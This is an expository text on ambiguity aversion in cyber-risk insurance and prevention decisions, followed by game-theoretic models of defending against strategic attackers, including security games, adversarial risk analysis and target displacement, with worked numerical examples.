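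A breach would cost a firm 1,000,000. One expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 10%, and the firm finds them equally credible. The firm cares only about money and is risk-neutral when it knows the probabilities. It can buy a control for 40,000 that halves the chance of a breach, whichever expert is right. Or it can buy one for 8,000 that blocks every attack if the true chance is 2% but none if it is 10%, perhaps because the higher figure assumes attackers skilled enough to get round it. The table shows the cost of the control plus the expected loss. The last column gives the certain cost that the firm would find just as bad as each option, under the smooth model with φ(U) = −e^(−0.00003U).

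| | If the chance is 2% | If it is 10% | Average | Worst case | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 79,800 |
| Control for 40,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 | 75,700 |
| Control for 8,000 | 8,000 | 108,000 | 58,000 | 108,000 | 86,500 |

A firm that averages the possible loss probabilities buys only the 8,000 control. A firm that plans for the worst case buys only the 40,000 control, as does the firm in the last column. If that last firm were a third as ambiguity-averse, it would buy neither.

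The important difference between the controls is the case in which each helps most. The expensive one reduces the expected loss by 50,000 if the chance of a breach is 10% but by only 10,000 if it is 2%, so it narrows the gap between the two cases. The cheap one helps only in the 2% case, where the expected loss was already lower, so it widens the gap.

With full cover, the firm pays the same whichever expert is right, so it would pay up to 60,000 for cover if it averages their estimates and up to 100,000 if it plans for the worst. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) used the smooth model to prove that ambiguity aversion always raises the amount a person will pay to eliminate a risk. It also raises the cover she buys against a single possible loss. Ren showed in *Three Essays on Insurance Demand for Ambiguous Atemporal and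 Temporal Risks* that Mossin's result still holds, so full cover is best if and only if the price is fair.

Arrow's result that a deductible is optimal still holds if only the chance of having a loss is ambiguous, and ambiguity aversion then lowers the best deductible. The result can fail if the chance of a large loss is ambiguous. In a numerical example by Alary and colleagues, a buyer with wealth of 3 may lose 1 or 2. The larger loss is impossible under one forecast and has a 50% chance under another. At a 20% loading, a strongly ambiguity-averse buyer with the best policy bears 0.59 if she loses 1 and 0.37 if she loses 2, whereas with a deductible she would bear the same amount in both cases.

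### Why two analyses of prevention disagree

Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower spending on prevention, even though prevention, like insurance, protects against loss. *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow 2011) found that it raises spending, while Alary and colleagues gave conditions under which it lowers spending. Both used the smooth model but made different assumptions about how prevention changes each possible probability of loss.

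Snow assumed one possible loss, L, and prevention that cuts every possible probability by the same proportion, like the 40,000 control. If e is spending on prevention, the probability of loss is θ·g(e), where θ is unknown and g falls as e rises. Expected utility for a given θ is then

u(w − e) − θ·g(e)·[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)].

Another unit of spending reduces the first term by the same amount whatever θ is, and changes the second term by an amount proportional to θ. For someone who averages over θ, the best amount to spend is where these two effects balance at the average θ. From there, an extra unit is worthwhile only if θ is above average. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to high values of θ, so she spends more.

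Alary and colleagues assumed instead that prevention lowers every possible probability of loss by the same number of percentage points. Its benefit is then the same in every case, but paying for it takes away more utility when the loss is more likely, because money matters more after a loss. A person who gives more weight to high probabilities therefore spends less on prevention. If prevention is also less effective when the probability is high, as with the 8,000 control, she has a further reason to spend less.

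With a single loss, the argument requires only risk aversion. With several possible outcomes, Alary and colleagues assumed that only the chance of one bad outcome is ambiguous, that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and that the outcome is bad enough that money is worth more in it than on average across the others. If the outcome is only mildly bad, the effect reverses. According to *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion*, Snow's result need not hold with more than two outcomes.

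Both results appear in the example if the firm is risk-averse. To see them, we can calculate how much a firm with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,200,000 would pay for each kind of control.

| | Most it would pay if it averages | Most it would pay if it plans for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Control that halves either probability | 53,700 | 78,800 |
| Control that takes one percentage point off either | 16,900 | 14,600 |

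The effect in Snow's case is much larger than Alary and colleagues' effect, which vanishes without risk aversion. A firm that is not risk averse would pay 10,000 for the control that lowers the probability of loss by one percentage point, whether or not the firm averages the experts' estimates. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails probably stops some proportion of attacks, however many arrive, which fits Snow's assumption. Closing one supplier's access to the network is closer to lowering the probability by a fixed number of points. It matters more whether a real control still works if the pessimistic expert is right.

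Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, considers Alary and colleagues' cases restrictive and moves the payment to an earlier period than the loss, as Menegatti did for known risks. The person then pays from this year's wealth, which is certain, so pessimism about next year does not make the payment more painful. If prevention lowers every possible loss probability by the same number of percentage points, constant ambiguity aversion does not change the amount a person will pay. Ambiguity aversion that weakens as the person's prospects improve, which Berger calls ambiguity prudence, increases that amount. But Berger's model, like Menegatti's, has no saving or borrowing, and Menegatti's result no longer holds when they are allowed.

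### How people and insurers price unknown risks

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) report the largest experiment on insurers in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*. They wrote to the 1,165 North American members of a society of actuaries and received 469 usable answers. The actuaries had to recommend a minimum price, excluding expenses, for a computer manufacturer's one-year warranty on a component that costs $100 to repair. Each actuary saw one of 24 versions of the question, with 10,000 or 100,000 computers and a failure probability of 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

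In some versions, the experts had tested the component and agreed on the probability. In others they disagreed, and respondents read that the same number was the actuary's best estimate but that she should not be at all confident in it. Failures were either independent or due to a shared manufacturing flaw, in which case all the components would fail or none would. The table gives the average ratio of expected loss to recommended price, so a lower number means a higher price.

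| | Independent failures | All fail or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Experts disagree | 0.56 | 0.36 |

A ratio of 0.85 means the price is about 18% above the expected loss, and a ratio of 0.36 means it is nearly three times the expected loss. Five of the six actuaries who refused to insure at all had seen the version with disagreement and a shared flaw.

Even when failures are independent, a risk-averse insurer that follows expected utility theory has reason to charge more if experts disagree about the probability of failure. If 10,000 components each have a 1% chance of failing, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 10. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the standard deviation is about 51, because an error in the estimate affects every component.

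The right-hand column is the sharper test. If all the components fail together, there are only two outcomes, and only the average probability matters to someone who maximises expected utility, so she should charge the same price whether or not the experts agree. But the actuaries charged far more when the experts disagreed.

The answers were hypothetical, and some actuaries may have suspected that a doubtful best estimate was too low. Insurers have reason to suspect this in a competitive market, where the firm that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. The manufacturer in the question had no competitors bidding, but the actuaries may have answered out of habit. Seventy of them explained their answers in notes. Most first calculated the expected loss, and 15 then multiplied it by an explicit factor for risk. One used 100/70 for an uncertain probability of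 1% and 100/80 for an uncertain probability of 65%.

Aversion to ambiguity also depends on how likely the loss is. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance* (1989) found that this aversion was strong for unlikely losses and faded as the probability rose. It was stronger among people setting prices for firms than among those buying as consumers. At high probabilities, consumers preferred the ambiguous risk.

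Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The professionals were told that two modelling firms either agreed that the annual chance of damage was 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Premiums for one-year policies were about 25% higher for the range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates. But 0.5% and 2% average 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged them would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues still found ambiguity aversion after allowing for this, but they put the average expected loss at $1,125, whereas 1.25% of the $100,000 claim is $1,250. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than those of the warranty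 experiment.

There is less evidence on prevention. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental investigation of the impact of ambiguity*, tested whether ambiguity changes how much people value self-insurance and self-protection. They found only weak evidence of any effect, and changing how they presented the ambiguity made no difference. The results also did not support a psychological model that had explained insurance prices well, in which people start from a best estimate of the probability and adjust it for other values it might take. In a laboratory insurance market that Colin Camerer and Kunreuther ran in 1989, prices for ambiguous risks tended to converge on those for known risks as participants traded.

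Ambiguity aversion therefore seems strongest in professionals who quote a price once, with no market to correct them. They may also have good reasons for caution. Clarke (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance*, argues that capital rules and unequal information make financial institutions behave as if they were averse to ambiguity, even if nobody working in them is.

### Insurers who plan for the worst

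*Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) models a market of competing insurers that are unsure of the distribution of losses and of investment returns. Each insurer plans for a bad case, with a penalty that keeps it from considering cases too far from its best model. Prices are generally higher than they would be without this uncertainty, and insurers raise new capital before their reserves run out.

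Prices can nevertheless fall below the average loss, making the loading negative. If investments tend to do well when claims are high, the risks of selling insurance and investing offset each other, and insurers with plenty of reserves pass some of this benefit on to customers. An insurer that loses money on its policies may therefore have priced them rationally, even under ambiguity.

This offsetting depends on a correlation that is hard to measure. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (Deng and Pang, 2026) compared American insurers' claims with stock-market returns over successive eight-year periods. The confidence intervals around the correlation were wide and often included zero. In the paper's model, the insurer knows the average and variance of each risk but only a range for the correlation. If its policies and its investments each have a standard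 deviation of 10, their combined variance is 200 with no correlation, 140 with a correlation of −0.3 and 260 with one of +0.3. An insurer that holds shares and thinks the correlation could be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.3 plans for a variance of 260.

As the range of possible correlations widens, the insurer reduces the product of its insurance business and its investments, though it may increase one while cutting the other more. Once the product reaches zero, widening the range further has no effect. Customers may bear part of the cost through higher premiums. The models of Chen and colleagues and of Deng and Pang show how ambiguity could affect prices, but their parameters are not estimates for any cyber market.

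### How far past frequencies can be trusted

Ambiguity matters partly because a single firm's experience reveals the probability only slowly. If the firm that gives equal credence to 2% and 10% has no breach for ten years, the odds move only to about 70:30 in favour of 2%, and its average estimate falls from 6% to 4.4%. An insurer with 500 similar and independent customers learns much faster. It would expect about 10 breaches in a year if the probability were 2% and 50 if it were 10%, so a single year would be enough to tell which was right.

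But this assumes that the probability stays the same. Even if breaches were independent, the 30 claims from 492 firms in the French survey would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 8%. Payouts in that survey nearly tripled as a share of premiums between 2021 and 2022. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of last year's rate, but it wouldn't show whether next year's will be the same.

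Counts of software flaws show how fast conditions can change. By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, which implies at least 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, against fewer than 700 in 2025. Although the share was stable, someone who had assumed a stable number of exploited flaws would have been wrong by a factor of two.

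Neither figure measures the chance that a given firm suffers a breach. Attackers may have time for only a limited number of targets, however many flaws they can choose from, and many of the new flaws may be in software that few firms use. Attackers may also exploit some of the 2026 flaws later. The constant share is a reason to doubt that breaches rose as fast as recorded flaws in earlier years, or will in future, only if exploited flaws and breaches are loosely connected. The counts don't show whether they are.

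A firm can still check how wrong its estimate would have to be to change its decision. In the example, the 40,000 control pays for itself on average only if the chance of a breach is above 8%, which requires at least 75% credence in the pessimistic expert. The 8,000 control pays for itself only if that credence is below 60%. If the firm's 6% came from last year's breaches and it thinks the rate may have doubled, it should buy the 40,000 control, which would save 60,000 on average at the doubled rate.

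### Information that an ambiguity-averse firm would rather not have

Defenders of Savage's theory, often called Bayesians, reply that ambiguity aversion may be common but is a bad way to make decisions. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that it leads people to make plans they will not keep and to turn down useful information.

In the example of the two experts, suppose a study could establish, before the firm spends anything, whether the chance of a breach is 2% or 10%. The firm would then buy the 8,000 control in the first case and the 40,000 one in the second, for an average total cost of 49,000. Without the study, its lowest average cost is 58,000, so a firm that minimizes average cost would pay up to 9,000 for the study. A firm that plans for the worst would pay nothing, because its worst case is 90,000 with or without the study.

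A firm may be better off not knowing which cloud provider holds its data. Suppose a flaw will let criminals into exactly one of two providers, and experts put the chance that it is the first anywhere from 25% to 75%. If a program has placed the firm's data with one of the two at random, with equal probability, the chance that the criminals reach the data is exactly one half, whatever the truth about the flaw. Full insurance against the 100,000 loss costs 60,000, which is more than the expected loss of 50,000, so the firm declines it.

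Now suppose someone offers to tell the firm which provider has its data. Whichever it is, the chance of a breach at that provider could be as high as 75%, so the worst case is an expected loss of 75,000, and the firm abandons its plan to go without insurance. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10,000 not to be told, and it would turn the information down even if knowing the provider also saved it 5,000 on backups.

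This resembles Wakker's argument against people who violate the independence axiom, and one answer to both is to decide in advance and keep to the plan. The firm must then ignore its later judgement that going uninsured is too dangerous, which is hard for a security manager who has just learned where the data is.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the set of probabilities so that a plan made in advance always agrees with the choices that follow. Deng and Pang use a set of this kind, in which the correlation can take whatever value is worst at each moment. In the cloud example, the firm would have to treat the chance of a breach as anywhere from 25% to 75% before it hears anything, and it would buy the insurance at once. Its plan and its later choices would then agree, but it would pay 10,000 more than the average loss, which it had every reason to put at exactly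 50,000.

The remaining answer to Bayesians is that consistency matters less than they think when there is almost no evidence for the probabilities. A firm that averages two experts' estimates of 2% and 10% because it has no reason to prefer either will make consistent plans, but it has no more evidence for 6% than for 4% or 8%. Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage himself, had considered Savage's axioms carefully and still wanted to keep choices that violated them.

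The practical case for averaging is strong for a firm that makes many unrelated decisions, since errors in different directions will partly cancel. The case is weaker if twenty controls all depend on the same guess about how often attacks will come, because the firm will be wrong about all of them together. But expected utility theory can account for that without any special attitude to ambiguity. A risk-averse firm that considers the twenty decisions together will already pay extra for controls that work when the guess is too low.

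## Defending against an attacker who responds

A firm that does not know whether its chance of a breach is 2% or 10% can hope to find out by collecting more data. But past data are a weaker guide to burglars and hackers, who can observe or guess at the defences before choosing a target. The probability of an attack then depends on the defences, so a defender who acts on an estimate may make that estimate wrong.

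### One guard for two buildings

Suppose a company owns a warehouse worth 8 and an office worth 4, and can afford one guard. A burglar takes everything in a building unless it is guarded. In the past, 70% of burglaries were at the warehouse. If the company treats 70% as fixed, it expects to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per burglary by guarding the warehouse and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by guarding the office, so it always guards the warehouse. The burglar notices and goes to the office every time. The company then loses 4 per burglary instead of the 1.2 it expected.

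The company can do better by making the guard's position unpredictable. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the warehouse on a given night. A burglary then costs 8(1 − p) on average at the warehouse and 4p at the office. These costs are equal at p = 2/3, where the company loses about 2.67 on average wherever the burglar goes. This holds even if the burglar knows p, as long as he cannot see where the guard is that night.

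If the burglar takes no notice of the guard and still goes to the warehouse 70% of the time, the company loses 2.67 per burglary by randomising, compared with 1.2 if it always guards the warehouse. Suppose the company thinks he responds with probability r and otherwise keeps to his old habits. Its expected loss from always guarding the warehouse is then 1.2(1 − r) + 4r, which is more than 2.67 once r exceeds about 52%. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* uses this kind of mixture for a government facing a terrorist who may or may not be strategic. For a budget that can be divided among many sites, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender should concentrate on priority sites when the threat is chance and spread the money when it is a strategic opponent.

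Game theorists call a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy. This one leaves the company with a one-third chance of losing 8 if the burglar picks the warehouse, or a two-thirds chance of losing 4 if he picks the office. Treating these two lotteries as equally bad means comparing their average losses, which requires measuring the losses in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If losing the warehouse would bankrupt the company and so be ten times as bad as losing the office, the lotteries would be equally bad when the company guarded the warehouse with probability p = 10/11.

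The burglar's response is therefore a reason to reject the fixed 70%, but not expected utility. Savage's version of the theory does require events whose probabilities the decision-maker cannot influence. The company can meet this requirement by assigning probabilities to the rules the burglar might follow, such as "go where the guard usually isn't", instead of to his destination.

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2016) describes applications to airports, ports, trains and wildlife parks. A defender may not know whether the attacker has studied the schedule, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that this often doesn't matter. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also be assigned to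 only some of them, the best schedule against an attacker who has studied it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who has not.

### Forecasts that attackers can use

The US Department of Homeland Security has estimated terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that this method was designed for machines and natural hazards, which don't change their behavior in response to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attack in the middle then becomes the most likely. An attacker who is unsure what will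 work might instead copy the experts' top choice, which would make that attack the most likely even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the forecast secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, he will choose B, the plan more likely to succeed, and it is best to defend only against B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will use B with probability 0.6 and switch to A otherwise. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and dividing the budget saves 576,000.

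Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous, because an attacker who can test both plans will find 28% of the time that neither works, and will not attack. But in their own example he is more dangerous. His chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't test anything, because he makes fewer attempts but none of them fail.

Past success rates can also mislead. In another of their examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so A looks like the weak point. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the B attacks. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A defender who strengthens her defences against A and pushes attackers towards B would roughly double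 the success rate of both groups.

Supporters of the formula replied that intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know when they estimate the probabilities. Brown and Cox answered that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts do not. They recommend considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for ambiguity. In the example with two plans, dividing the budget leads to at most 144,000 deaths on average, whether the attacker can test neither plan, only B, or both. Defending only against B could lead to 342,000.

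### Deriving the probability of an attack

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, keeps expected utility and calculates the probability of attack as part of the analysis. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a simple case. An attack costs the attacker 100 and brings him 200 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80% of the time against an undefended system and 20% of the time against a defended one. Defence costs the defender 100, and a successful attack costs her 200.

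She first works out what he will do. If she does not defend, he gains 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 on average by attacking, so he attacks and she loses 160 on average. If she defends, he would lose 60 on average by attacking, so he stays away and she loses only the 100 she spent. She should therefore defend. If she had assumed a fixed 50% chance of attack, she would have calculated an expected loss of 80 without the defence and 120 with it, and left the system undefended. That assumption ignores deterrence, which accounts for most of the defence's value.

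In practice she does not know what a successful attack is worth to him. Suppose she thinks every value from 100 to 600 is equally likely. He attacks an undefended system if the value exceeds 125, a 95% probability, and a defended one if it exceeds 500, a 20% probability. Her expected loss is then 152 without the defence and 108 with it.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set out the general method for an attacker who sees the defence before he acts:

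1. The defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker's utilities, and about his beliefs, with probability distributions.
2. She draws one set of utilities and beliefs at random and, for each possible defence, finds the attack with the highest expected utility for him.
3. She repeats this many times. The share of draws in which attack a is his best reply to defence d is her probability p(a | d).
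4. She chooses the defence that maximises her own expected utility, Σ p(a | d) × EU(d, a), summed over the attacks.

A Bayesian game, the standard game-theoretic model of players with private information, leads to the same defence in this case. But it assumes that both sides use the same distribution over the attacker's possible types, and that each knows the other does. Banks and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when enemies hide what they know. If the two sides act without seeing each other's choice, the two methods can lead to different defences.

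### A document company and its competitor

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simplified real case, a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The company faces accidental fires, computer viruses and a competitor who may knock its website offline by flooding it with traffic. Its market share is worth €1.5 million in profit over the next year. It would lose about €10,000 for each hour offline, and the whole amount after five to eight days. The competitor would gain whatever the company lost.

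The competitor can make up to 30 attempts. Each costs him €792 and, if it gets through, takes the site down for about four hours. Each attempt also has a 0.2% chance of being detected, which would cost him about €2.4 million in fines, damages and lost business. Rios Insua and colleagues assume he likes risk but do not fix exactly how much. They simulate his choice 1,000 times for each level of protection the company could buy, measured in gigabits of hostile traffic absorbed per second. The last two columns of the table follow from their assumptions about traffic and the length of outages.

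| Protection | Cost | Average number of attempts | Attempts that get through | Average hours offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 27.8 | 100% | 111 |
| 2 gigabits | €2,400 | 27.8 | 95% | 105 |
| 5 gigabits | €3,600 | 26.6 | 44% | 47 |
| 10 gigabits | €4,800 | 21.3 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 gigabits | €12,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The competitor never attacks if the company buys the most expensive protection, and always attacks otherwise. The company could choose among 40 combinations of controls and four insurance options. The best choice was the 1,000-gigabit protection, a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance, with an expected utility of 0.9954 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having no controls and no insurance gave 0.8246. Under the company's utility function, the best choice is equivalent to a sure cost of about €20,000, and having no controls or insurance is equivalent to a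 sure cost of about €820,000.

The ranking of the best options is less reliable. Replacing the comprehensive policy with a traditional one lowered expected utility to 0.9950, equivalent to an extra cost of about €1,800. But with these controls, the comprehensive policy's only extra benefit in the model is virus removal, which saves about €134 a year and adds €100 to €200 to the premium. The gap therefore probably comes from random variation in the simulation. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the results are because the best options are so close.

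Their utility function also does not match their description of the company as risk-averse. It makes a certain loss of €2.66 million as bad as an even chance of losing nothing or €7 million, although the average loss from that gamble is €3.5 million. The company buys insurance anyway, because the model's premiums are at most €700 and the average payout for fire alone is about €19,000. Protecting the website makes sense whatever the company's attitude to risk, since without protection the attack is certain and would cost far more than €12,000.

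### Guessing an enemy's preferences

The competitor's attitude to risk matters. With 10-gigabit protection, an attempt brings him about €1,200 on average and costs him about €5,650, mostly because of the small chance that he is detected. A risk-neutral competitor would not attack, and the company could save €7,200 by buying the cheaper protection. The attacker in the simulation makes 21 attempts because Rios Insua and colleagues, who had no data on the real competitor's preferences, assumed he had a strong taste for long shots.

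The usual criticism of adversarial risk analysis is that a defender who cannot estimate the probability of an attack is hardly better placed to estimate the attacker's utilities. Banks and colleagues agree that all versions of the method take significant effort. They reply that the defender needs only a distribution over the attacker's preferences, and that breaking the forecast into his goals, resources and beliefs works better than asking experts directly for an attack probability. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) add in *Insider threat modeling* that game theory requires more inputs. With five players acting at the same time, adversarial risk analysis requires the defender to describe four opponents, while a Bayesian game requires each player's beliefs about every other, or 20 distributions.

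The method also shows which guesses matter. Whether the company should spend an extra €7,200 on the stronger protection depends on the competitor's taste for risk. If he likes risk, saving that money would cost the company about €25,000 in lost business, so it should buy the stronger protection unless it is more than about 70% sure that he does not like risk.

If the attacker cannot see the defence, trying to predict him leads to a regress. The defender must work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. In the guard example, each extra step of reasoning reverses the company's choice. If it expects the burglar to follow his old habits, it guards the warehouse. If it expects him to foresee this, it guards the office, and if it expects him to foresee that too, it goes back to the warehouse.

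Banks and colleagues would stop reasoning about the attacker where the defender has no more information, and use a distribution that favours no option for the rest. They also cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two steps ahead. But a burglar who thinks one step further than the company can still exploit its choice. If the company considers the two buildings equally likely targets, its average loss is 2 if it guards the warehouse and 4 if it guards the office, so it always guards the warehouse and the burglar robs the office.

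For any fixed probabilities of the attacker's choice, the expected loss from randomising is a weighted average of the expected losses from the defender's separate options, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. Randomising helps only if the attacker's choice depends on the defender's schedule. A defender who may face the same attacker repeatedly should therefore assume that the attacker watches the schedule, even if he cannot see tonight's guard.

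The game theorist John Harsanyi made a related objection in 1982 in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He was replying to Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, who had proposed in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's moves, as to any other uncertain event, and maximise expected utility. Harsanyi argued that this ignores the information that the opponent is rational. Adversarial risk analysis uses much of that information by deriving the probabilities from the opponent's own decision. It assigns zero probability to any attack that, whatever the defender does, is worse for the attacker than some other attack. It can also combine theories of how the attacker behaves, for example by giving one-third credence each to an attacker who plays an equilibrium, one who follows habit and one who reasons a single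 step ahead.

### Attacks that move to another target

A burglar who avoids a guarded building may rob the neighbours instead. Suppose a criminal will attack exactly one of two firms, and each would lose 1,000 if attacked. He chooses the less protected firm, or picks one at random if they are equally protected. Protection costs a firm 100, and its only effect is on which firm he chooses.

| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not protect |
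|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 100 + 500 = 600 | 100 |
| Firm does not protect | 1,000 | 500 |

Each firm does better by protecting, whatever the other does, so both protect and end up with an expected cost of 600 instead of 500. The reverse problem occurs with contagion between linked firms, where each firm protects too little because its partner gets part of the benefit.

In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2002; published in 2005), Lakdawalla and Zanjani use this effect to explain why governments support terrorism insurance more generously than natural disaster insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government committed more than $250 billion over three years to back terrorism insurance, whereas the federal flood insurance programme could borrow up to $1.5 billion.

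In their model, terrorists divide their resources between attacks on many targets and peaceful activities such as propaganda, and each extra unit spent on a target adds less to the chance of success than the one before. When one target visibly protects itself, the terrorists move resources away from it. Some go to peaceful activities, which is deterrence, and the rest go to other targets, which is displacement. Total spending on violence falls, but spending on attacks against every other target rises.

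Private owners therefore spend too much on visible protection. A tax on it would be the most direct remedy, but a government would struggle to tell whether a builder avoided the city centre for fear of terrorism or for some other reason. Lakdawalla and Zanjani suggest subsidising insurance instead. Insured owners usually take less care, and here that moral hazard is useful. In the example with two firms, full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on protection would cost each firm 500, and neither would spend the 100 on protection. Lakdawalla and Zanjani also count national prestige among the benefits, since a country may not want its businesses to abandon prominent buildings.

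An insurance subsidy makes people buy too much coverage, so it only partly solves the problem and works best alongside other measures such as public policing. It cannot end an arms race in which terrorists put all their resources into attacking the weakest target. Each owner then gains by spending slightly more on protection than the others, and only free, full insurance for everyone would stop owners from outspending one another.

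The argument reverses when attackers cannot see protection. They then cannot avoid the protected targets, so an owner who invests makes attacks less rewarding everywhere. Lakdawalla and Zanjani cite a study of Lojack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, as an example. Private owners spend too little on hidden protection because others share the benefit, so a government might tax insurance to encourage it. Hidden protection deters attackers only if they have some peaceful alternative that they value, so it does not deter fanatics who would put everything into violence anyway.

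Brown and Cox draw the opposite conclusion about America's terrorism insurance, arguing that it weakens owners' incentive to make power grids and pipelines more resilient, and so may create more attractive targets and more attacks. The disagreement is partly about what owners would do without insurance. A fence mainly moves the attack elsewhere, but a grid that recovers quickly reduces the harm wherever the attack falls. Even in the example with two firms, protection is worth its cost to the two firms combined if it also makes more than a fifth of attacks fail.

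Computer security includes both kinds of spending. A criminal can scan the internet for unpatched servers, so patching may send him to another firm, but he cannot easily see a firm's backups or staff training. Displacement also requires that he have limited time or money. Patching does not divert criminals to other firms if they automate their attacks and already try every firm. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model identifies the conditions for a subsidy, but it contains no estimates for terrorism or cyber crime, so it does not show that those conditions hold.

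### How people choose targets

All these models need some account of how attackers choose. The strictest assumes that they always pick the target with the highest expected payoff. A common alternative, quantal response, assumes that they usually choose better targets but make mistakes. The probability of attacking target t is

q(t) = e^(λU(t)) / Σ e^(λU(s)),

where U is the target's expected payoff to the attacker and the sum runs over all targets s. If λ is 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect choice.

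Suppose the burglar values the buildings at 8 and 4 and has a λ of 0.2. If the guard is at the warehouse 80% of the time, the burglar expects 1.6 there and 3.2 at the office, yet he chooses the office only 58% of the time. This schedule is close to the best against him and costs the company 2.53 per burglary instead of 2.67. The gain is small, and the company loses 3.2 if he always picks the better target. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats deceptive defences designed for quantal-response attackers as insurance against misjudging the attacker.

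Researchers have tested such models by asking volunteers to play the attacker. In a 2009 experiment by James Pita and colleagues, the volunteers saw only a few examples of where the guards went. Guard schedules did better when they allowed for anchoring, a tendency to assume that the guards are spread more evenly than they are.

Thanh Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test in 2013. According to *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), the data cover 44 games with 8 targets and 3 guards, and another 44 with 24 targets and 9 guards, with 30 to 45 attacks recorded in each game. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the expected payoff in the quantal response formula with a weighted sum,

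w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty if caught).

De Nittis and Trovò report that this model predicted the volunteers' choices better than the expected payoff did. This is evidence against the idea that attackers maximise average points, but it is less clearly evidence against expected utility. If there is no penalty, an attacker who maximises expected utility ranks targets by the chance of finding no guard multiplied by the utility of the reward, and the logarithm of that product is a sum of two terms. Nguyen and colleagues had too few choices from each person to fit individual weights, so they fitted one set to the whole group. The model therefore describes an average attacker, who may not resemble any real person.

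A more accurate prediction of attacks does not always produce a better defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning* compares two ways of training a model of the attacker. The first fits the model to the attacks and then plans a defence against it. The second trains the model directly to improve the defender's results. On the volunteers' data, the second method generally did better, by as much as 33% in games with 8 targets, though not when it had fewer than ten of these games to learn from. The volunteers' choices also depended on things the models left out, such as where a target appeared on the screen.

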